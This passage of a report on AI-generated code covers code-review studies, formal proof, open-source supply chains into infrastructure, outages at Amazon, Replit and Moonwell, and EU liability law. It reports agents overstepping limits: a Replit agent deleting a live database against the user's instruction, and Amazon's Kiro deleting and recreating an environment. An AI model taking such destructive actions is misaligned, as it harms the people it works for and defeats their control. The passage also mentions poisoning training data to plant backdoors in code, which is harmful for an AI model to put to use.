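| A broken method of protecting passwords | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

"Eight times" refers to the odds, not the detection rate. Counting both flaws together, the first group had 8 finds and 58 misses, and the second had 44 finds and 38 misses. The odds of finding a flaw rose from 0.14 to 1.16, a factor of about eight. The share of flaws found rose from 12% to 54%, a factor of about four and a half.

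One sentence of instruction still produced a large gain, but people who knew what kind of problem to look for missed nearly half of the flaws. Adding a security checklist didn't significantly improve the result, even when Braz and colleagues tailored it to the code. The only person who found the logging flaw without the instruction worked at a bank that warned its staff about this mistake.

Telling Priya's reviewer to "check for security problems" might not help, because double payment isn't an obvious security flaw. An instruction to "check what happens if a reply gets lost" probably would help, but somebody would have to know to write it.

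### Does an AI label make reviewers more careful?

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% reported demanding more evidence for AI-generated pull requests than for human ones. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 44% said they would block an AI-generated change, while 19% said they would block a human one.

Experiments offer less support. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labeled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at a passage when it had the label. Their eye jumps were about as long with the label as without it, which suggests they weren't reading in finer detail. The researchers planted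 faults to make the task realistic but didn't measure whether participants found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

Two other experiments found no clear effect of the label on reviewers' judgments. Singh and colleagues, as summarized by Rahman and colleagues, asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision. Labeling the revision as human or AI work made no statistically supported difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), each participant rated four pieces of code, some with planted bugs. The author's supposed job title biased the ratings, but a statement that the author had used AI did not.

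These results support rules that limit size and complexity more than rules that require labels. Coding agents often produce the kind of changes such limits would restrict, like the long Claude Code pull requests in Kraishan's data.

### Overreliance

People may also stop looking for faults once an AI tool has produced something that works. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 sessions in which developers coded with an AI assistant. In one, the assistant wrote a page for editing a user's profile that took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could have edited anyone else's profile. The developer noticed immediately. Another developer asked the assistant whether there were further security concerns, and it raised a type of attack that the developer hadn't considered. The other 12 either didn't check for security or were happy with code that still had vulnerabilities.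 The sample is small, and the developers were writing code rather than reviewing a colleague's, but under many policies the person who prompts the model is supposed to be the first to review its code.

The volume of code adds to the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) mentions a mid-sized company whose management ordered developers to double their output with AI. The review load doubled too, and AI review largely replaced human review. Among the developers the study surveyed, those who used AI review didn't report less difficulty keeping up, and some worried about relying on it too much.

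Lighter review doesn't always lead to visible damage. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company with a similar order, perhaps the same one. After an AI-labeled change, its author submitted a bug fix within a week 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes, but also submitted a new feature 4.8 points more often. People who used AI were busier, and the remaining difference was small enough to be chance. The method can't link a fix to the change that caused the bug, and it misses faults that nobody noticed or that someone else repaired. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every weak review lets a serious fault through.

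### A second model as the reviewer

Yang, He and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University ran the largest recent test of AI reviewers, reported in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026). They collected 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. An AI reviewer counted as catching the bug if one of its first five comments identified it. The best reviewer, using Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs, at about $3 and ten minutes per change. Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, caught 47.7%.

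The AI reviewers performed up to 25.5% worse on two large private codebases at one company. These codebases are probably closer to a bank's software, and more of their bugs depended on information outside the changed lines. The AI reviewers also did worse on large changes, and some relied on a misleading description or comment.

Yang and colleagues took half their bugs from human review comments and half from problems found after the merge. The 50% catch rate they report for human reviewers follows from that split, since they didn't test any people. Their scoring also ignores false alarms, even though the best reviewer wrote about six comments per change and someone has to read the mistaken ones.

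In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models review 90 patches to Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. The most accurate setting, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches (45%) and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones (6%). At low effort, the same model accepted 67% of the wrong patches.

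This example applies those error rates to 1,000 patches that pass their tests, of which 167 are wrong. That is roughly the share the researchers found among AI-generated Django patches on a public benchmark.

| | Wrong patches | Correct patches |
|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer accepts | 76 | 785 |
| AI reviewer rejects | 91 | 48 |

The reviewer would raise the share of accepted patches that are correct from 83% to 91%, at a cost of about 12 cents per review. That is a good bargain for most software, but 91% is far too low for a flight computer. About a third of the reviewer's rejections would be mistakes, so a person would need to check those too.

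The true miss rate may be lower than 45%, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original bug report may not have asked for the behavior the stricter test checked. If so, accepting those patches was reasonable. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product relies on AI review, which makes the modest result more believable.

A model can catch some of the faults in its own code. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports that models asked to review their own code identified 70 of 89 proven vulnerabilities (79%). The information needed to avoid many of these flaws was apparently available to the models but not used when they generated the code. Telling them to write secure code lowered the share of vulnerable output by only 4 percentage points. The review test included only vulnerable samples, so a model that flagged every sample would have scored 100%.

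### What a proof can't cover

*Broken by Default* proved those flaws with a solver, a program that searches for a mathematical solution to a set of conditions. The researchers described the code as formulas and used the solver to search for an input that would trigger the flaw. It found such an input in 1,055 cases. Six ordinary scanning tools together missed 97.8% of these proven flaws.

Developers can also use such tools to show that no bad input exists. They write a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do, and the tool tries to prove that the code satisfies it for every possible input, whereas tests try only some inputs.

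Take a function that moves money between two accounts, with all amounts in whole cents:

```python
def transfer(balance, payer, payee, amount):
    balance[payer] -= amount
    balance[payee] += amount

# Specification: the total of all balances stays the same.
```

The function can never create or destroy money, because it changes one balance by −amount and the other by +amount, and these add up to zero whatever the amount is.

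But the amount could be −10,000. A thief who sends a stranger that amount gains 100 dollars, and the stranger loses 100. The total stays the same, so the function meets its specification. More proving wouldn't reveal the problem, because the specification doesn't prohibit theft.

If the developer adds a second property, that the payee's balance never falls, the proof fails and the tool can give an amount of −1 as a counterexample. She then makes the function refuse negative amounts. The function could still let someone pay from an account that isn't theirs, because neither property covers permission. The proof also wouldn't catch Priya's program calling the function twice for one payment, because each call satisfies both properties.

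Formal proof has remained rare because it takes so much labor. The proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of under 10,000 lines, took researchers roughly 20 person-years and was finished in 2009. Language models could greatly reduce that labor, since a model can write the proof as well as the code, and an independent checker will reject a proof that doesn't hold. Reviewers could then concentrate on the specification, which is often shorter than the code. If the model writes the specification too, a knowledgeable person still has to review it. For banking software, for example, a reviewer who knows how people steal from banks would need to check how the specification handles negative amounts.

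## How does AI-generated code reach critical infrastructure?

AI-generated code can reach banks, hospitals and utilities inside open-source components, without those organizations ever deciding to accept it. Most of the software they run contains such components, which neither they nor their suppliers wrote. They can choose who reviews the code their own developers write, but they have much less say over code that comes from outside. New EU laws make the manufacturer of the finished product responsible for the code in these components, regardless of who or what wrote it.

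### From a patch to a water tank

Suppose an open-source library, numread, turns text such as "4.72" into numbers. Lena, a volunteer, asks a coding agent to make it faster. The new code passes all the project's tests, but it returns 0 for an empty field, where the old code reported an error. A manufacturer uses numread in a controller for water tanks. When a level sensor fails and sends an empty reading, the controller treats the tank as empty and keeps filling it until it overflows.

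The code changes hands four times between Lena and the water utility:

| Handover | Rule that applies | What gets left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Lena to numread | The project's AI policy, which here requires disclosure in the pull request | Her prompts, and any sign of how closely she read the result |
| numread to a Linux distribution | The distribution's policy, which covers its own packaging work | The pull request, including Lena's disclosure |
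| Distribution to manufacturer | The manufacturer's rules for suppliers, and any standard for its industry | The individual changes, which are now part of one numbered version |
| Manufacturer to utility | The purchase contract | Usually the source code itself |

A ban at the second handover wouldn't stop Lena's code. Gentoo's ban doesn't cover the software that the distribution packages, and the ban Debian rejected wouldn't have either.

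Distributions also copy fixes from new versions into the older ones they still support. A package labeled 3.1 may then contain code written for 3.2, so a package can include newer code even if its version number predates coding agents.

The manufacturer could still look up numread's history and find Lena's pull request, but it would have to do this for every change in every component, and many pull requests contain no disclosure. Sandelin traces a similar path for a military command system, down to firmware from hardware makers whose practices outsiders can't see. Some projects record which code AI wrote, so his claim that nobody along the way does is slightly too strong, but those records are rarely passed on with the code. He also says Anthropic began offering Claude Code free to up to 10,000 open-source maintainers in February 2026, which will probably increase AI use at the start of the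 path.

### What the parts list shows

The manufacturer's software bill of materials (SBOM) might describe the library like this, in a common format called CycloneDX:

```json
{
  "type": "library",
  "name": "numread",
  "version": "3.2",
  "supplier": { "name": "numread project" },
  "licenses": [ { "license": { "id": "MIT" } } ]
}
```

The entry identifies the component but doesn't record how it was written. A yes-or-no field for AI use wouldn't help much. If 200 people had made 4,000 changes to numread, the accurate answer would usually be that AI wrote some of it, and the manufacturer would have to rely on the project for even that answer. Newer formats can also list AI models, but those are models that run inside the product.

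An SBOM helps a manufacturer find affected products. Once somebody discovers the empty-field fault, the manufacturer can search its SBOMs for numread 3.2 without knowing who wrote the faulty line.

### The chance of avoiding it

Suppose 30% of open-source projects use coding agents, roughly in line with the estimates for established GitHub projects, and a product has components from 20 independent projects. The chance that none of those projects uses an agent is 0.7 to the power of 20, or about 1 in 1,250.

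Some of the other 1,249 may contain no AI-generated code. A project can count as using an agent because of a single configuration file, and the product may include a version from before the project adopted the agent. If half of the projects that use an agent had AI-generated code in the version that the manufacturer shipped, 15% of components would contain some. The chance that a product contains none would then rise to 0.85 to the power of 20, or about 4%.

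The result also depends on the assumption of independence. Suppose half of all products use components from a group of projects in which 10% use agents, and the other half use components from a group in which 50% do. The average is still 30%, but about 12% of products in the first half and almost none in the second would avoid agent-using projects. That is 6% of all products, more than 70 times the original figure.

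But many products have far more than 20 components. Even if only 2% of projects used agents, a product with 300 independent components would have about a 0.2% chance of avoiding those projects.

These calculations suggest that a supplier can rarely promise a product free of AI-generated code. They don't measure faults, and Lena's agent might just as easily have removed a fault as added one.

### What has failed in production

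No public report appears to trace a failure at a hospital or utility to AI-generated code in a library, but investigators would seldom have the records to make that connection, as with device recalls. The best-documented failures happened at technology and cryptocurrency companies, and several didn't involve faulty AI-generated code.

In July 2025 an AI agent from the coding platform Replit deleted the live database of a customer, the investor Jason Lemkin, who reported that he had told it not to change anything without permission. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and promised to keep test databases separate from live ones. Better code would not have prevented the deletion, because the problem was that the agent had too much access.

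In December 2025, a tool that customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, use to track spending stopped working in one region. The *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour outage. Unnamed employees told the newspaper that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026). Amazon confirmed the interruption but blamed "user error", specifically a role with the wrong permissions, and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

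The two sides disagree mainly about what to call the cause. In the newspaper's report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said the AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and nobody else had to approve the change. Amazon told the paper the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests it saw the lack of a second reviewer as part of the problem. The paper also reported a second incident, but Amazon says the claim that it affected AWS is "entirely false".

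Amazon's shopping site had several outages in one week in March 2026. In one, customers couldn't check out or see prices, and more than 22,000 users reported problems, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon attributed that outage to "a software code deployment". An internal briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a wider trend of incidents, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The newspaper also reported that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting, according to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026).

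Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, it said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI. Outsiders can't check these statements, but the first is compatible with the briefing note. An engineer who acts on a model's bad advice has made an AI-assisted change, even if they typed all of it themselves, and a ban on AI-generated code wouldn't have prevented it.

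Incident databases can hide disputes over what caused an outage. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, presents inadequate review of AI-generated code as the established cause and includes AWS among the services affected. Amazon denies that coding fault, so anyone counting such entries would record a disputed cause as fact.

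A pricing error at Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lender, is a clearer example of a coding fault. In February 2026, Moonwell valued a token worth roughly $2,200 at about $1.12 because its software took the token's price in ether, another cryptocurrency, and never converted it to dollars. Moonwell confirmed the error, which left it with about $1.8 million in bad debt. The evidence of AI involvement is the public commit history, which lists Claude as a co-author. The co-author credit doesn't show whether Claude or a person wrote the faulty part. The people who approved the change also missed the error.

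### Who answers for inherited code in the EU

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security duties for hardware and software that connect to a device or network. It doesn't distinguish AI-generated code from any other. According to the text in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act*, the maker of the water-tank controller must:

- take care that outside components don't compromise the product's security, even free ones from volunteers
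- report any vulnerability it finds in numread to the project, fix it in the controller, and share the fix if it has written one
- deal with vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years
- sign a declaration that makes it responsible for the product's compliance.

The duty to share fixes could conflict with a project's ban on AI-generated code. A manufacturer that used a model to fix a flaw in QEMU would have to send QEMU the code or documentation, but QEMU's policy would require the maintainers to refuse the code. The act doesn't require a project to accept what it receives.

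Lena probably has no duties under the act. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the act generally doesn't cover code that people share publicly without commercial intent. A foundation that gives sustained support to software intended for commercial use has lighter duties, such as maintaining a security policy.

The act also leaves out much of the software in the sectors this report has covered, because it excludes medical devices, certified aviation products and products made exclusively for defense. An infusion pump therefore stays under the medical device rules, while an ordinary server that collects the pump's data would probably fall under the act.

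The duties begin in stages. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* gives the dates for the act, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) gives the date for a separate law on compensation.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| September 11, 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: manufacturers report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
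| December 9, 2026 | Product Liability Directive: new liability rules for products sold from this date |
| December 11, 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: main obligations, including the SBOM |

A manufacturer that learns of an attack exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and more details within 72. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) notes that this duty continues after support for the product ends, and that even a media report can trigger these deadlines. A manufacturer without an SBOM may struggle to tell whether news about numread concerns its controllers, yet the duty to keep one starts 15 months after the duty to report.

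The act is about security, so it covers the empty-field fault only if an attacker could exploit it, for example by sending the controller empty readings. If the sensor breaks and the overflow floods a neighbor's house, the Product Liability Directive is more relevant.

The directive treats software as a product. The neighbor would have to prove that the controller was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can't avoid liability through a contract, according to Reed Smith, and failing to provide security updates can count as a defect. The directive excludes open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a product is liable for it, according to the website Cyber Laws.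 The neighbor could therefore sue the controller's manufacturer over Lena's code. The utility couldn't recover its own business losses under the directive, which compensates only individuals.

A manufacturer has a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although countries may remove this defense, as Finland does. The defense would hardly help here, since one test with an empty field would have revealed the fault. The directive also lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, so prompt logs and review records could end up in court. This gives companies a reason to keep good records, though it may tempt some not to keep any.

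Older controllers stay under the previous rules, though a substantial modification or update can bring them under the new directive, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). EU countries must also write the directive into national law. With less than four months left to do so, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and Reed Smith found no public progress in five countries, including Spain and Greece.

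### What agencies tell infrastructure operators

Government advice to utilities concentrates on AI that runs in their systems. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and seven other agencies, covers AI in the equipment that controls physical processes. It tells operators to ask suppliers for a software bill of materials (SBOM) and for details of how a product uses AI. The maker of a water-tank controller could truthfully answer that the product contains no AI even if a model had written half its code, so a utility that wants to know about AI-generated code has to ask about it separately.

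Some of the advice would still help with Lena's fault. The agencies recommend testing AI systems away from live equipment first and having a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. Both precautions make sense for any new controller software.

Other guidance deals with access. On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026) and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK recommended never giving AI agents broad access to critical systems and using them only for low-risk tasks, according to *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026). That advice addresses what went wrong at Replit, but it wouldn't stop a fault that arrives in a library. In April, CISA and four partner agencies had advised operators to assume that attackers are already inside their industrial networks and to check every request for access, according to CSO Online's *Dismantle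 implicit trust in OT networks, CISA tells critical infrastructure operators* (2026). Those checks would make it harder for an attacker to send the controller false readings.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has addressed AI-generated code more directly, describing vibe coding in March as "an intolerable risk for many organisations as things stand", according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber pros must grasp the vibe coding nettle, says NCSC chief*. But its chief executive, Richard Horne, argued that well-designed tools could make software more secure. None of this advice is binding on utilities.

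### Controls at the start or the end of the path

A utility could try to influence how people write the code in its products or limit the damage that faulty code can do. Suppose 500 utilities use the controller, and each one's sensor eventually fails. A reviewer at numread has a 60% chance of catching Lena's fault. Each tank can also have a float switch, which mechanically cuts power to the pump when the water gets too high and works 90% of the time.

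| Protection | Chance of at least one overflow | Average number of overflows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 500 |
| Review at numread | 40% | 200 |
| Float switches | Almost 100% | 50 |
| Both | 40% | 20 |

The review protects either all 500 utilities or none of them. The switches almost never prevent every overflow, but they make it extremely unlikely that one mistake causes hundreds of tanks to overflow. They also work whether a person or a model wrote the code, and a utility can install them without anyone else's cooperation. A utility with a limited budget should usually fund controls at the point of use first.

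But a float switch can't detect a controller that adds too much chlorine or leaks customers' data, and every utility has to pay for its own. Better code review at numread would cost far less in total, but volunteers would do the work and the utilities would get most of the benefit.

If a model turns out to be compromised, records of authorship show which code to check first. Sandelin cites research in which contaminating 160 of 80,000 training files was enough to make a model produce code with hidden backdoors. Keeping authorship records for every component is unrealistic, but a manufacturer could request them for the few components that can cause physical harm.

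Refusing AI-generated code is also risky. In an article from the Australian university UNSW, Debi Ashenden and Daniel Riedel argue that attackers already use AI to find and exploit flaws faster, so defense organizations need AI-assisted development to keep up. Riedel runs a software and AI company, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but faster attacks are a problem for utilities too. A water utility that kept its controllers on software from before coding agents existed would avoid Lena's fault, but it would also miss every security fix released since.
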